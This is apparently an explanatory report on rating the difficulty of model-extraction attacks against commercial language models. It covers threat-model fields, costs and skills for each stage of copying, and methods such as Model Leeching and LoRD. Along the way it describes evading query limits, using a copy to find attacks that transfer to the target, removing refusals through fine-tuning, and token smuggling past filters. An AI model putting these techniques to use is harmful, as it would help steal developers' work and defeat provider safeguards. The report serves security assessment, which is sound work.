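# Rating how hard it is to copy a large language model: threat models, attacker resources and complexity scores

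## Model extraction and what a complexity rating says

Model extraction is an attack on a machine-learning model that its owner keeps private but lets other people use. The attacker sends the model many inputs, records the outputs, and trains a new model on this data. If this works, the new model behaves much like the original, even though the attacker never had access to the original's files. Large language models, which read and write text, can be very expensive to develop, so companies, security researchers and, more recently, legislators want to know how hard they are to copy. Several published guides rate the difficulty in one word, such as "low" or "high", but their ratings differ.

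### How queries become a copy

Developers of commercial language models usually keep them on their own servers and sell access through an API (application programming interface), which lets a customer's program send text to the model and receive text back. Each message the customer sends is called a query, or prompt. Providers differ in what they return. Ti, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Reverse Engineering of Language Models*, sort access into three levels. With black-box access, the user sees only the text of the answer. Grey-box access adds intermediate information, chiefly probabilities. A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and at each step it computes a probability for every token it might write next. White-box access means having the model's parameters, or weights, which are the numbers set by training. Anyone who downloads an open model such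 as DeepSeek or Qwen already has its weights, so they don't need to extract it.

Output probabilities are very useful to an attacker because they contain more information than the text alone. Suppose a model finishes a sentence with "Paris". From the text, the attacker learns only which word the model chose. If the attacker can also see that the model gave "Paris" a probability of 0.90 and "Lyon" 0.06, they can train a copy to reproduce those probabilities too.

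The copying itself has three phases, which Zhao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey on Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses for Large Language Models*, set out formally. Call the target model M. The attacker writes N prompts, x₁ to x_N, where the query budget (the number of queries the attacker can afford or the provider allows) limits N. The attacker then stores each prompt together with the target's answer, M(x). Last comes the training of a surrogate model M′, which means choosing, among all the models the attacker is able to train, the one that makes this sum as small as possible:

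Σ L( M′(xᵢ), M(xᵢ) )

L is the loss, a number that grows as the surrogate's answer departs from the target's. For example, a hypothetical firm that wants a model for answering insurance complaints might send 20,000 complaints to a commercial model, keep the replies, and fine-tune (continue training) an open model on the complaint-reply pairs. The open model can already write English, and fine-tuning trains it to answer complaints the way the target does.

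Engineers routinely copy models' skills for legitimate reasons, using a technique called distillation. Frontier Model Forum's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026) describes it as a cheap way to transfer skills from a large "teacher" model to a smaller "student" with little loss of performance. The Forum, an industry body, distinguishes authorised distillation from adversarial distillation. Both use the same training method, so the difference is whether the copying is permitted. This makes difficulty harder to judge, because part of the skill an attacker needs is ordinary professional skill.

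The idea is older than chatbots. Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues (2016), in *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs*, studied services on which companies such as Amazon and BigML let customers query much simpler models, ones that sort inputs into classes. These services returned a confidence value along with each class, and for some models that was enough to give everything away. Logistic regression, for instance, computes its confidence as

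p = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·x + β))

where x holds the d features of the input, w holds their d weights, and β is a constant. Taking the logarithm of p/(1 − p) turns each answer into a linear equation, w·x + β = a known number, with d + 1 unknowns in all. So d + 1 random queries will very probably settle the whole model: three queries, if it has two features. On Amazon's service the researchers needed 650 queries and 70 seconds to obtain an exact equivalent of one such model, which they had trained themselves as a stand-in for a victim's. They also tried the obvious defence of withholding the confidence values. Their attacks still worked on several kinds of model but needed up to 100 times as many queries.

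A language model has billions of unknown parameters and passes its inputs through many non-linear layers, so an attacker cannot solve for the parameters with school algebra. To copy the whole model's behaviour, the attacker has to train a surrogate.

### Five attacks that share a name

People use "extraction" and "theft" for at least five different attacks on language models. Zhao and colleagues divide query-based attacks into three groups by whether the attacker wants the model's functionality, its training data or its prompts. Their functionality group includes two attacks that are better treated separately.

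In functional extraction, the attacker copies the target's behaviour by training a surrogate model, as in the insurance example and the published Model Leeching attack of Birch and colleagues. In parameter recovery, the attacker computes some of the target's actual weights from its outputs. Ti and colleagues describe how Carlini and colleagues did this in 2024. For each query, a language model produces a raw score for every token in its vocabulary. It computes this long list of scores from a much shorter list of internal numbers, so when the lists from many queries are set side by side as the columns of a matrix, they vary in far fewer independent directions than there are tokens. Counting those directions by singular value decomposition, a standard matrix calculation, gives the width of the model's hidden layer, and the same calculation lets the attacker reconstruct the final layer. That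 layer is a small part of the model, and Zhao and colleagues judge complete recovery "impractical" for models with billions of parameters.

In training-data extraction, an attacker gets a model to repeat text it memorised during training. In an early demonstration, a team again led by Carlini repeatedly queried GPT-2 with empty prompts or random snippets of internet text and found memorised passages among the answers. The attack can reveal private information such as phone numbers, but it doesn't produce a copy of the model.

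Prompt extraction targets the instructions a business writes to steer a model it rents. For example, a tutoring company might spend months refining hidden instructions that make a general chatbot teach maths patiently. A rival who gets the application to reveal those instructions has copied the company's work but not the underlying model.

Weight theft needs no queries, because the attacker steals the files that hold the model's parameters. RAND's report on securing model weights, by Nevo, Karpur and colleagues, calls the weights "the crown jewels of an AI organization's work". *Picking AI's brain*, a summary of that report's attack routes by the law firm Hogan Lovells, lists bribes, extortion, insiders and compromised suppliers. It lists model extraction and distillation separately, under attacks specific to AI.

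An assessor (the person or team who assigns the rating) can learn very little about one of these attacks from the difficulty of another. For example, extracting memorised text from a model requires no training run, and an attacker can bribe an employee without using any machine learning. But reference works define model extraction differently. *Model extraction and theft*, an online guide to AI security requirements, quotes two of the definitions. The glossary of NIST, the US standards institute, defines it as an attack aimed at a model's architecture and parameters, while MITRE ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems, describes adversaries extracting "a functional copy". Japan AI Safety Institute's *Known Attacks and Their Impacts on AI Systems* treats model extraction, prompt stealing and the gathering of training information as separate attacks, whereas Zhao and colleagues count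 all three as model extraction. Two assessors rating "model extraction" can therefore easily have different attacks in mind.

### What counts as a good copy

Even functional extraction can have more than one goal. Jagielski, Carlini and colleagues (2019), in *High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks*, distinguish task accuracy, the share of inputs on which the surrogate model gives the correct answer, from fidelity, the share on which it gives the same answer as the target model, right or wrong. These goals conflict wherever the target makes a mistake, because a surrogate that answers correctly there no longer matches the target.

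If a target model gets the first eight questions on a ten-question test right and the last two wrong, a surrogate that repeats all ten answers has 100% fidelity and 80% task accuracy. A surrogate that answers all ten correctly has 100% task accuracy but only 80% fidelity, because it disagrees with the target on the last two questions. A third surrogate that misses only questions seven and eight matches the target's 80% accuracy, but the two models agree on only six of the ten questions. Equal benchmark scores are therefore weak evidence that a surrogate is a faithful copy.

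Which measure matters depends on the attacker's goal. An attacker who wants a product to sell needs the copy to be accurate, but doesn't need it to reproduce the target's mistakes. Those mistakes matter if the attacker plans to test other attacks on the copy before trying them on the target, because a weakness found in the copy is useful only if the target shares it.

The goals also differ greatly in difficulty. Jagielski and colleagues call task accuracy the easiest. The hardest goal that an attacker can pursue through inputs and outputs alone is functional equivalence, which means agreement on every possible input. They prove that, in the worst case, a small two-layer network 3k units wide can take on the order of pᵏ queries to extract, where p is the number of values each input feature can have. For 8-bit image pixels p is 256, so with k = 4 a network just twelve units wide could take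 about 4.3 billion queries. The proof concerns specially constructed networks and gives no estimate for ordinary ones. High fidelity has also been hard to achieve in practice. *Beyond Slow Signs in High-fidelity Model Extraction* (2024) cites a study in which the attacker had the target's full training data and training settings, yet the best copy reached only 93.4% fidelity.

Fidelity is harder to measure for language models because two answers can differ in wording but agree in substance. Zhao and colleagues note that exact matching is impractical for models that generate long text. Anyone reporting the fidelity of such a copy therefore has to decide first what counts as the same answer.

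### Complexity, severity and risk

An attack's complexity rating measures only how hard the attack is for the attacker. *Securing Educational LLMs* (Zahid, Sewwandi and colleagues, 2025) defines attack complexity as the extent of the actions an attacker must take, judged by the specialised skills needed, the knowledge of the model or its infrastructure, and the ease of exploitation. Other schemes also count money, computing power or favourable circumstances. High complexity is good for the defender, which confuses readers used to scales on which "high" means danger.

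A complexity rating does not measure the likelihood that anybody will try the attack, which depends on motive and opportunity as well as difficulty. Nobody needs to extract a model whose developer gives the weights away, however easy it would be, while a very valuable model may attract a steady stream of attempts even if the attack is hard. The rating also does not measure damage, the harm that follows if the attack succeeds. Risk combines likelihood with damage. If the chance of a successful extraction this year is one in fifty and the loss would be $10 million, the expected loss is $200,000. The complexity of the attack affects that figure only through the one-in-fifty chance of success.

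Severity is a less precise term. It usually combines how bad an attack is with how readily someone could exploit it, so it already includes complexity or something close to it. Zahid and colleagues score the two separately, and the scores can differ widely. Token smuggling, in which an attacker disguises banned words so that a filter misses them, has low complexity in their taxonomy, which is part of the reason it is rated among the "critical" attacks on language models in education.

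An alarming attack can also be less of a threat if it is hard to carry out. In *Operational Feasibility of Adversarial Attacks Against Artificial Intelligence*, Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues at RAND (2022) examined attacks designed to hide objects from US military AI systems. They found many of the attacks infeasible in the field, partly because the attacker would need to know so much, although the academic literature had suggested that most of those systems were in constant danger.

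### Who relies on the ratings

Security teams are the most obvious users of a difficulty rating, because they cannot defend against everything at once and it helps them decide which attackers to plan for and which safeguards to buy first. Hodgson, Schwindt and colleagues (2026) wrote RAND's *AI Security Guide and Risk Assessment Tool* for developers, security experts and policy professionals. The accompanying tool recommends security controls based on the user's answers.

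Governments have also begun to rely on such judgements, often without giving an explicit rating. *AI Distillation Attacks*, from the AI policy think tank IAPS, argues for export controls partly on the grounds that distillation at scale still takes substantial computing power, so restricting that power restricts the attack. This argument would be much weaker if a small budget were enough. In April 2026, the US House Foreign Affairs Committee unanimously passed a bill that calls model extraction by "entities of concern" a national security threat and provides for identifying and punishing those responsible (CNAS, 2026). Punishing named entities makes most sense if few actors can mount the attack. If anyone with a credit card can do it, limits on what each customer may request are likely to achieve more.

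Published ratings of model extraction conflict. Zahid and colleagues rate model theft through black-box queries as high in complexity. RAND's *Model Extraction*, an entry in the guide by Hodgson and colleagues, rates the attack's difficulty as low to moderate where safeguards are absent and its consequence as high. A company might therefore put extraction near the bottom of its list of threats or near the top, depending on which rating it used. There is no agreed standard, and Alhajjar, Romanosky and colleagues (2026) say in *A Structured Approach to Identifying and Characterizing AI Vulnerabilities* that the field still needs clear rules for classifying weaknesses specific to AI.

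The two ratings may not describe the same thing, so both could be right. The Waikato entry describes an attacker deriving the target's architecture, parameters and hyperparameters (the settings chosen before training). That sounds like parameter recovery, but the steps it lists are those of functional extraction. RAND's entry is about duplicating what the model does, and its rating assumes that nobody has set limits to hinder the attacker.

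## Writing down the threat model before rating

An assessor can prevent this kind of mismatch by writing a threat model before choosing a level. A threat model describes the attacker's goal, access, knowledge and resources, and the safeguards the attacker must overcome. It should also include a test of success, because an assessor can't rate how hard a model is to copy without first deciding what counts as a copy.

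Suppose the insurance firm's 20,000 complaints concern home insurance. For each one, the target model recommends a decision (uphold, reject or refer to a human) and drafts a reply, and the firm sees only the text it returns. Changing any of these facts can make the model much easier or harder to copy.

### NIST's attacker dimensions

NIST publishes a standard vocabulary for describing attackers in *Adversarial Machine Learning* (AI 100-2; Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025). This taxonomy classifies attacks by the type of AI system, the stage of the system's life cycle at which the attack happens, and the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge.

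An attacker's goal may be to stop other people using the system (an availability breakdown), make it produce wrong outputs (an integrity violation) or get restricted information out of it (a privacy compromise). For generative AI, the taxonomy has a fourth goal, misuse enablement, in which the attacker gets round the owner's restrictions on what the system will produce. Model extraction counts as a privacy compromise even if no personal data leaks, because researchers in this field use "privacy" to cover a model's secrets as well.

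Capabilities are what an attacker controls. For generative AI there are four: the training data, the model's parameters, outside resources such as web pages that the model reads as it works, and query access. Model extraction needs only query access, but the extent of that access varies. A provider may return probabilities and let customers adjust how the model picks its words, or it may return only text.

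In NIST's scheme, knowledge ranges from white-box, where the attacker knows everything about the system, including its training data and architecture, to black-box, where the attacker knows little or nothing. Grey-box is anything in between, such as knowing the architecture but not the parameters. Ti and colleagues use the same three terms for levels of access, so an attacker who receives token probabilities but knows nothing about how the target was built has grey-box access in their scheme and black-box knowledge in NIST's. It is safer to record access and knowledge in separate fields and describe each in words instead of using these labels.

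NIST's categories make a good checklist, but they are too coarse to support a rating. "Privacy compromise, query access, black-box knowledge" describes both the insurance firm and someone trying to compute the weights of the target's final layer. NIST defines model extraction narrowly, and the only example in the taxonomy's chapter on generative AI is the recovery of such a layer. So an assessor rating functional extraction can use NIST's dimensions but will have to write out the goal.

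### The goal

In their survey of attacks on language models, Zhao and colleagues distinguish general functionality extraction, which uses a broad and diverse set of prompts, from targeted extraction of a narrow ability. The insurance firm has a narrow goal. If it instead wanted everything the target can do, including translation, programming and legal drafting, and spread the same 20,000 queries over a hundred such tasks, it would have 200 examples of each.

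An attacker may instead want the target's reasoning behaviour, meaning how it works through new problems. This is harder to copy than a set of decisions, since a surrogate model can learn to reject complaints about slow leaks without learning to read an unfamiliar policy.

Recovering the exact parameters is harder still. The firm's 20,000 replies may be enough to train a useful complaint handler, but they are far too few to determine the values of billions of weights. Extracting a functionally equivalent copy is also out of reach in general. Vassilev and colleagues cite Jagielski and colleagues' finding that this problem is NP-hard, which means that no known method stays fast in the worst case as models get bigger.

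Some attackers want the copy only as a stand-in for testing further attacks. In *Model Leeching* (2023), Birch, Hackett and colleagues sent ChatGPT-3.5-Turbo the questions from SQuAD, a public set of questions about short passages, and trained a much smaller model on the replies. Their best copy exactly matched the target's answer 73% of the time. They then looked for misleading sentences that made the copy answer wrongly when added to a passage, and tried the most effective ones on ChatGPT-3.5-Turbo. This raised the attack's success rate on the target by 11%. The copy was therefore of some use as a stand-in, even though it disagreed with the target on more than a quarter of questions and would fail a strict test of fidelity.

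Specialists sometimes confuse these goals too. Carlini and colleagues recovered a model's final layer, and Zhao and colleagues classify that work as general functionality extraction, although that layer alone isn't a working copy of the model.

### Access

Access covers everything the provider returns and every setting the customer may change. Suppose the target rejects a complaint about a burst pipe. If the attacker sees only the decision and a letter, the surrogate has to learn the rule from many such cases. If the provider also shows the model's reasoning (the policy excludes gradual damage, and the photographs show old corrosion), the attacker can train the surrogate on those steps, and the surrogate will probably need fewer examples to handle similar complaints correctly.

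According to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks*, the three US agencies documented attempts to extract chain-of-thought reasoning, the intermediate steps a model writes on its way to an answer. Attackers apparently consider this reasoning worth the effort to extract. China has rejected the allegations.

Token probabilities matter more for some goals than for others. They would help the insurance firm, but it can manage without them. An attacker who wants the final layer's weights depends on the model's token scores, or on settings that reveal them indirectly. A provider who withholds both makes that attack far harder but barely hinders the firm. If an assessor writes "API access" without saying what the API returns, readers can't tell whether the attacker can get these scores.

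Fine-tuning access needs its own line in the threat model. Some providers let customers fine-tune a model that stays on the provider's servers. Vassilev and colleagues class this as control over the model, because it changes the model's parameters, and note that attackers can use it to remove a model's refusals. If the target declined to discuss a third of the complaints, a firm with fine-tuning access might obtain answers that a firm without it could not. Vassilev and colleagues also report that fine-tuning makes training data easier to extract, but that is a different attack and shouldn't affect the rating for model extraction.

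### Knowledge of the target and its data

*A Systematic Survey of Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2025) notes that an attacker might already know the target's architecture, the kind of data it was trained on, how its developers trained it and where it runs. How much each of these helps depends on the attacker's goal.

For functional extraction, knowing the architecture may help very little. An attacker needs a surrogate with enough capacity for the task, but most commercial language models are transformers, a standard network design, and anyone can download an open one. If the insurance firm learned how many layers the target has, it would probably not change its attack.

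The same kind of knowledge can be decisive when the attacker wants a hidden number. The systematic survey describes how Wang and Gong recovered a training setting called the regularisation coefficient, λ. Developers of some models add a penalty R to the loss L to keep the weights θ from growing too large, and λ sets how heavily the penalty counts. Training that reaches its optimum stops where the two slopes cancel out:

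∇L(θ) + λ∇R(θ) = 0

In a model with a single weight, if the slope of the loss is −0.6 and the slope of the penalty is 3, then λ must be 0.2. An attacker who knows the model's architecture and parameters can calculate both slopes, so λ is the only unknown. An attacker without the parameters has to recover them first, which may be harder.

Attackers can also learn about a model by querying it. The survey also describes a method by Oh and colleagues, who trained a separate model to predict a target's architecture from its answers to chosen inputs. The assessor should therefore record what the attacker knows at the start and count any queries used to learn more against the query budget.

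Data often matters more than architecture. The insurance firm holds 20,000 real complaints, so its queries resemble the work the copy will do. A rival with the same budget but no complaints would have to write or generate some, and if those were all tidy and grammatical, its copy might do badly on real ones.

### Queries, computing power, time and staff

The query budget is the easiest resource to put a number on. Zhao and colleagues express the attacker's problem in the systematic survey as choosing the most informative set of queries that the budget allows:

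maximise I(Q; M) over all sets Q with |Q| ≤ B

Here Q is the set of queries, |Q| is their number, B is the budget, M is the target model and I measures how much the answers reveal about M. With a budget of 20,000 queries and 20,000 complaints, the insurance firm sends them all. If the budget is only 2,000, it has to find the tenth of its complaints that would improve the surrogate most. When 15,000 of the 20,000 are near-identical disputes about stolen bicycles, most of a random sample will be wasted on those. Methods for choosing well exist, but using them takes additional skill, so a smaller budget can raise the expertise an attack needs as well as limit the data.

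Computing power limits what the attacker can do with the replies. A firm that can rent several high-end processors for a week can fine-tune a fairly large open model on the 20,000 replies, but a firm with one office computer can only fine-tune a small one, which may miss the target's finer distinctions. The threat model should also include the attacker's deadline, because an attack that takes six months is useless to someone who needs a product in one month.

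The attacker's general expertise belongs under staff. "Two engineers who have fine-tuned open models before" is a much better entry than "skilled attacker". If a claims manager who had never trained a model replaced those engineers, and everything else stayed the same, the firm would first have to hire someone or learn how to train models.

### Safeguards in force

The threat model should give exact figures for safeguards wherever the assessor can get them. If the provider allows each customer 2,000 queries a day, the insurance firm can collect the 20,000 replies it needs in ten days. If the limit is 100 a day, it needs 200 days, and with a 30-day deadline it would collect only 3,000 replies. The lower limit would probably leave the firm with a worse copy or none at all, even though the attacker, target and method are the same.

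That calculation assumes the firm uses only one account. Vassilev and colleagues warn that motivated attackers with enough resources can get past query limits and the detection of suspicious queries. eSecurity Planet reports that the campaigns the US agencies described switched access routes automatically after a block and checked whether the provider had changed the model's behaviour to thwart them. A limit that stops a small firm may only slow down a well-funded one, so an assessor should record how the provider enforces the limit (per account, per verified company, or per payment method) and whether the attacker in question could plausibly evade it.

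Some safeguards belong in the threat model but shouldn't change the rating. Differential privacy, for example, limits how much anyone can learn about a single record in the training data. Vassilev and colleagues point out that it offers no guarantee against model extraction, because it protects the data and not the model.

### The test of success

A usable test specifies a task, a measure and a pass mark. For the insurance firm, the test could require the surrogate to reach the same decision as the target on at least 90% of 1,000 complaints that neither party has used before. Comparing decisions also keeps differences in wording from affecting the result.

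The same attack can count as a success or a failure depending on the pass mark. Birch and colleagues spent $50 and 48 hours on queries and reached 73% exact agreement. With a pass mark of 70%, an assessor would record a cheap success by an attacker who knew nothing about the target's architecture. With a pass mark of 90%, the assessor would record a failure and still not know how much money or time a success would have taken.

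The pass mark also needs a baseline, which is the score possible without extracting anything. If the target upholds 70% of complaints, a program that upholds every complaint agrees with it 70% of the time. Birch and colleagues trained comparison models on SQuAD's published answers, without using ChatGPT, and found that the extracted models' exact-match similarity to the target was at most 10.49% higher than the comparison models'. Most of the 73% agreement therefore came from both models being fairly good at the same public task, and meeting a pass mark of 60% would have been almost no evidence of extraction.

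### A finished threat model

For the insurance firm, the completed fields could look like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Goal | Copy the target's decisions on English-language home-insurance complaints, for use in a product |
| Access | Text of replies through a paid API; no token probabilities, visible reasoning or fine-tuning |
| Knowledge | Public documentation only; architecture and training data unknown |
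| Resources | 20,000 real complaints and as many queries; rented processors for one week; two engineers with fine-tuning experience; 30 days |
| Safeguards | 2,000 queries a day per verified company; monitoring of unknown strength, assumed not to block the firm |
| Test of success | Same decision as the target on at least 90% of 1,000 unused complaints; always answering "uphold" scores 70% |

The table labels the monitoring entry as a guess because outsiders rarely know how well a provider monitors its traffic. Stating the assumption at least lets a reader who knows more adjust the rating.

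### Common faults

The most common fault in a threat model is a missing success test, which usually shows as a verb such as "replicate", "duplicate" or "mimic" with no number after it. The formal threat model in Zhao and colleagues' survey of language models specifies black-box access and a query budget, but requires only that the surrogate replicate the target's input-output pattern. That is enough for a survey, but not for a rating. RAND's entry, which describes a copycat model trained on thousands of question-and-answer pairs, likewise does not specify how good the copy has to be. Without a pass mark, one assessor can rate extraction easy and another can rate it hard, and both can be right, because a rough imitation takes fewer resources than a faithful one.

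A second fault is to describe an attack as "black-box", with only an ordinary customer's view in the access field, and then justify a high rating by citing knowledge of the target's internals. If the attacker needs that knowledge, the assessor should explain where it comes from. If not, it cannot count towards the difficulty. Often the assessor means knowledge of machine learning in general, which belongs under staff. The definitions used by Zahid and colleagues make this mistake easy, because they allow a "high" rating either for specialised skills and tools or for in-depth knowledge of the model or its infrastructure. They rate black-box model theft as high, so that rating has to be based on skills and tools, unless their attacker knows more than "black-box" suggests.

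Assessors also mix weight theft with queries, for example by listing bribed employees and stolen files next to rate limits. Salminen and Bruny, the lawyers who wrote the Hogan Lovells summary, reasonably put both kinds of attack in one list, because they were surveying every way a developer might lose control of a model. But a single rating for the whole list would be useless, because if stealing the files is very hard and querying the API is fairly easy, "moderate" describes neither. Side-channel attacks, which Vassilev and colleagues include under model extraction, should also be rated separately from queries. They involve, for instance, measuring a device's electromagnetic emissions or running a program on the same machine as the model, which a customer who only has access over the internet can't do. Each of these kinds of attack needs its own threat model.

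Finally, many assessors don't mention safeguards. RAND states in its entry that the rating assumes none, and adds that models with complex outputs, such as those that control machines, are harder to copy. A reader whose provider enforces strict limits can therefore see that the rating doesn't apply. When an assessor leaves the safeguards field empty, the reader can't tell whether the rating applies. Two assessors who both write "through the API" may be assuming different limits, one of 100 queries a day and the other no limit.

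## Estimating the skill, data and money an attacker needs

A threat model records what the attacker has, but the assessor also needs to estimate what the attack requires. The simplest way is to take each stage in turn: writing the prompts, collecting the target model's answers, and training the surrogate model on them. The stages require different skills and cost very different amounts. The work involved is worth estimating because at least one published taxonomy bases a "high" rating on it.

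### Model Leeching from start to finish

The 2023 Model Leeching attack is a convenient first case because Birch and colleagues recorded most of what they spent. They assumed a weak attacker, with API access to ChatGPT-3.5-Turbo but no knowledge of its architecture or training data, and assumed that rate limits would not stop this attacker. Their task was SQuAD, in which a model answers each question by picking out a few words from a passage.

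The attack had four phases. In the first, prompt design, the researchers studied how the target answered this kind of question, wrote a template that could hold any passage and question, and checked that a program could read the replies. They describe this as several rounds of trial and error. In the second phase, data generation, a script sent the target 100,000 SQuAD questions, which took the 48 hours and cost the $50. Of these, 16,665 failed because the request went wrong or the reply was unusable, leaving 83,335. In the third phase, they used 76,130 of the replies to train six small open models and kept the other 7,205 for testing. In the fourth, they tried further attacks on the copy.

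Birch and colleagues found that the best copy's answers matched ChatGPT's exactly 73% of the time. They also marked both models against SQuAD's own answers. The copy scored 75% on exact match and 87% on F1, which gives partial credit for overlapping words, while ChatGPT scored 74% and 87%. If the correct answer is "burst copper pipe" and the model writes "copper pipe", its exact match score is 0. F1 combines the share of the model's words that are right (2 of 2) with the share of the right words it found (2 of 3), which gives 0.8.

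So a model less than a hundredth of the target's size did just as well on this one task. The comparison models trained on SQuAD's published answers scored about as well, so the $50 paid for labels. Birch and colleagues estimate that a commercial labelling service would have charged $3,600 for the same job. That saving matters far more for a task like the insurance firm's, where nobody has published the answers.

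In the fourth phase, misleading sentences chosen using the copy raised the attack's success rate by 26% on the copy and 11% on ChatGPT. Birch and colleagues attribute the difference to ChatGPT's size and to its additional training on human feedback, which the copy never had. This phase takes some knowledge of adversarial attacks. An assessor rating only the copying should leave it out, because the attacker already has the copy by then.

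### Writing the prompts

This stage needs people who understand the task and have the patience to test wordings. Anyone who has built a product on a language model has done similar work. For the insurance firm, a claims handler who knows which complaints are difficult may contribute more than a machine-learning engineer.

Attackers can easily find queries to send to the model they want to copy. *An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks* (2026) lists what earlier attackers sent: random words, text from Wikipedia, SQuAD-style prompts and questions about a particular field. Liu, Zhao and colleagues assembled 100,000 queries entirely from public sources for *Do Defenses Against LLM Extraction Work Across Attacks?* (2026). Four-fifths came from a published collection of real conversations with chatbots, and the rest from eleven public datasets of maths, science, general knowledge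 and common-sense questions.

An attacker who can't find enough questions can have a model write them. For *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023), Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues started with ten factual questions and answers and had ChatGPT produce 6,000 similar ones. One of the attacks that Liu and colleagues tested began with three questions. It added 498 more with templates and another 499 by asking follow-up questions about the target's answers.

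Choosing the right questions is harder. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026), a review, describes how the developers of a small reasoning model called s1 chose theirs. They had two open models attempt each problem and a commercial model mark the attempts against reference solutions. They discarded as too easy any problem that either open model solved. This kind of filtering takes computing time before training starts and requires correct answers. The insurance firm has 20,000 complaints but no official decisions to mark against, so it would have to pay claims staff to write some or skip the filter.

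Attackers can also reduce the total number of queries they need by using earlier answers to design later queries, according to the systematic survey by Zhao and colleagues.

### Collecting the answers

Collecting answers is mostly ordinary programming. A script has to send each prompt, store the reply, retry after errors and discard unusable replies. Birch and colleagues achieved about 35 queries a minute. At that rate, the insurance firm's 20,000 complaints would take less than ten hours if the provider set no limit.

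Assessors often forget to count the queries that return nothing usable. In *Reasoning-Trace Collapse* (2026), researchers asked GPT-5-mini, an OpenAI model, to explain the reasoning behind 2,674 known answers. The first attempt produced 1,915 usable explanations and the second another 493, which left 266 examples with none. Birch and colleagues got no usable reply to one query in six. At that rate, the insurance firm would need about 24,000 queries to get 20,000 usable replies, which would take twelve days instead of ten at a limit of 2,000 queries a day.

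The content of the replies matters as well as their number. *The Distillation Game* (2026) reports an experiment in which a small open model learned from three commercial models' outputs in different formats. The small model learned most from full reasoning traces, which set out the steps leading to an answer, less from summaries of the reasoning, and generally least from answers alone.

This stage is not technically difficult while the provider tolerates the traffic. Once the provider enforces limits or closes accounts, it can become the hardest of the three and require skills that have little to do with machine learning.

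### Training the surrogate

Training is the most specialised stage, but an attacker can download nearly everything needed for it, including open models to start from, free software libraries to run the training, and settings published by other researchers. *m1* (2025), for example, trained models for medical reasoning using a standard library and settings copied from the s1 researchers. Training a model with 7 billion parameters took minutes on eight H100s (Nvidia data-centre processors), and a model with 32 billion parameters took a few hours on sixteen.

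The original *s1* (2025) run was about as cheap. Its researchers fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, an open model from Alibaba, on roughly 1,000 reasoning traces in 26 minutes on sixteen H100 GPUs. That is about seven GPU-hours (one GPU-hour is one GPU running for an hour), which *Deep Learning for Physicists* prices at a few tens of dollars. Neither figure includes any failed runs or the time the researchers spent selecting the data.

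The hard part is noticing that training has gone wrong and knowing what to change. According to *Beyond Trajectory Imitation* (2026), training on another model's reasoning is sensitive to data quality and prone to memorisation. It also suffers from exposure bias. The surrogate continues from the teacher's text during training but from its own text in use, so an early mistake can put it in a situation it never encountered in training.

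Good answers from the target may also train the surrogate poorly. *Beyond the Answer* (2026) notes that a detailed derivation can contain all the right reasoning in a form that the smaller model struggles to learn. An experienced engineer would suspect this when a surrogate fails to improve, while a beginner might just buy more data.

More data can make the copy worse. Liu and colleagues tested four attacks with 100, 1,000 and 10,000 queries, using an open model with 70 billion parameters as the target and one with 8 billion as the surrogate. Plain imitation gave about the same accuracy on test questions at every size, but at 10,000 queries its text resembled the target's much less closely. Model Leeching became less accurate with more queries, most sharply between 1,000 and 10,000. Liu and colleagues did not retune the training for each size, which kept the comparison fair, but a careful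 attacker would. This stage requires the expertise to check the copy's progress and adjust the settings, which might have prevented the decline.

| Stage | Skill | Available ready-made | Example of time or cost | What stays hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing prompts | Knowledge of the task; practice with prompts | Public question sets and chat logs; models that write more questions | Mostly staff time | Covering the whole task; choosing informative questions |
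| Collecting answers | Ordinary programming | The provider's API | 48 hours and $50 for 100,000 queries (Birch and colleagues) | Obtaining the reasoning; limits and monitoring |
| Training the surrogate | Experience of fine-tuning | Open models, free libraries, published settings | 26 minutes on sixteen H100s (*s1*) | Diagnosing bad runs; fitting the data to the surrogate |

A team like the insurance firm's, with two engineers who have fine-tuned open models before, could handle all three stages with ready-made tools. A claims manager working alone could probably do most of the first stage, but would need help with the second and would likely get stuck in the third.

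### A training method designed for aligned models

Some attacks require more than standard fine-tuning. Plain imitation trains the surrogate to give a high probability to the exact words the target wrote. Liang, Ye and colleagues (2025) argue in *"Yes, My LoRD." Guiding Language Model Extraction with Locality Reinforced Distillation* that this is poorly suited to modern chat models because of how developers train them. After a model has learned to predict text, developers align it, usually by having people compare pairs of answers and then training the model to make the preferred kind more probable. The target has therefore learned from contrasts between better and worse answers, but an imitator sees only one answer to each prompt and can't tell which of its features matter.

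A surrogate trained on few queries tends to memorise particular wordings. Liang and colleagues checked for this by comparing how the surrogate and the target ranked the most likely next words, where a correlation of 1 means the same order. After plain imitation, the correlation was 0.78 on the training prompts but 0.27 on new ones. With their own method, Locality Reinforced Distillation (LoRD), it was 0.88 and 0.64. The surrogate had scored 0.68 on new prompts before any training, so on this measure LoRD largely avoided the damage that imitation did but did not improve on the starting point. It did bring the surrogate's probabilities much closer to the target's.

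LoRD trains the surrogate on pairs of positive and negative answers without needing humans to compare them. For each prompt x, the attacker obtains the target's answer M(x) once, and the surrogate generates two answers. As training proceeds, the attacker measures how much the surrogate's probability for each of its two answers has changed. The answer whose probability rose more becomes the positive example, y⁺, and the other becomes the negative one, y⁻. Because the target's answer guides the training, an answer that becomes more probable is likely to resemble it. If y⁺ is still not probable enough and its probability has not risen enough, the attacker uses M(x) as the positive example instead.

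Training then reduces this loss, where P is the surrogate's probability for an answer:

L = σ( log[P(y⁻)/P(y⁺)] + clip( log[P(y⁻)/P(M(x))] ) )

The function σ maps any number to one between 0 and 1, and clip limits the second term to keep training stable. The loss depends only on the ratios between the answers' probabilities. If all three answers are equally probable, both logarithms are 0 and the loss is 0.5. If training then makes y⁺ four times as probable as y⁻, and M(x) twice as probable as y⁻, the logarithms become −1.39 and −0.69. Their sum is −2.08, so the loss is σ(−2.08), or about 0.11, provided that clip doesn't change the second term. The loss falls because the surrogate now gives the better answers higher probabilities than y⁻.

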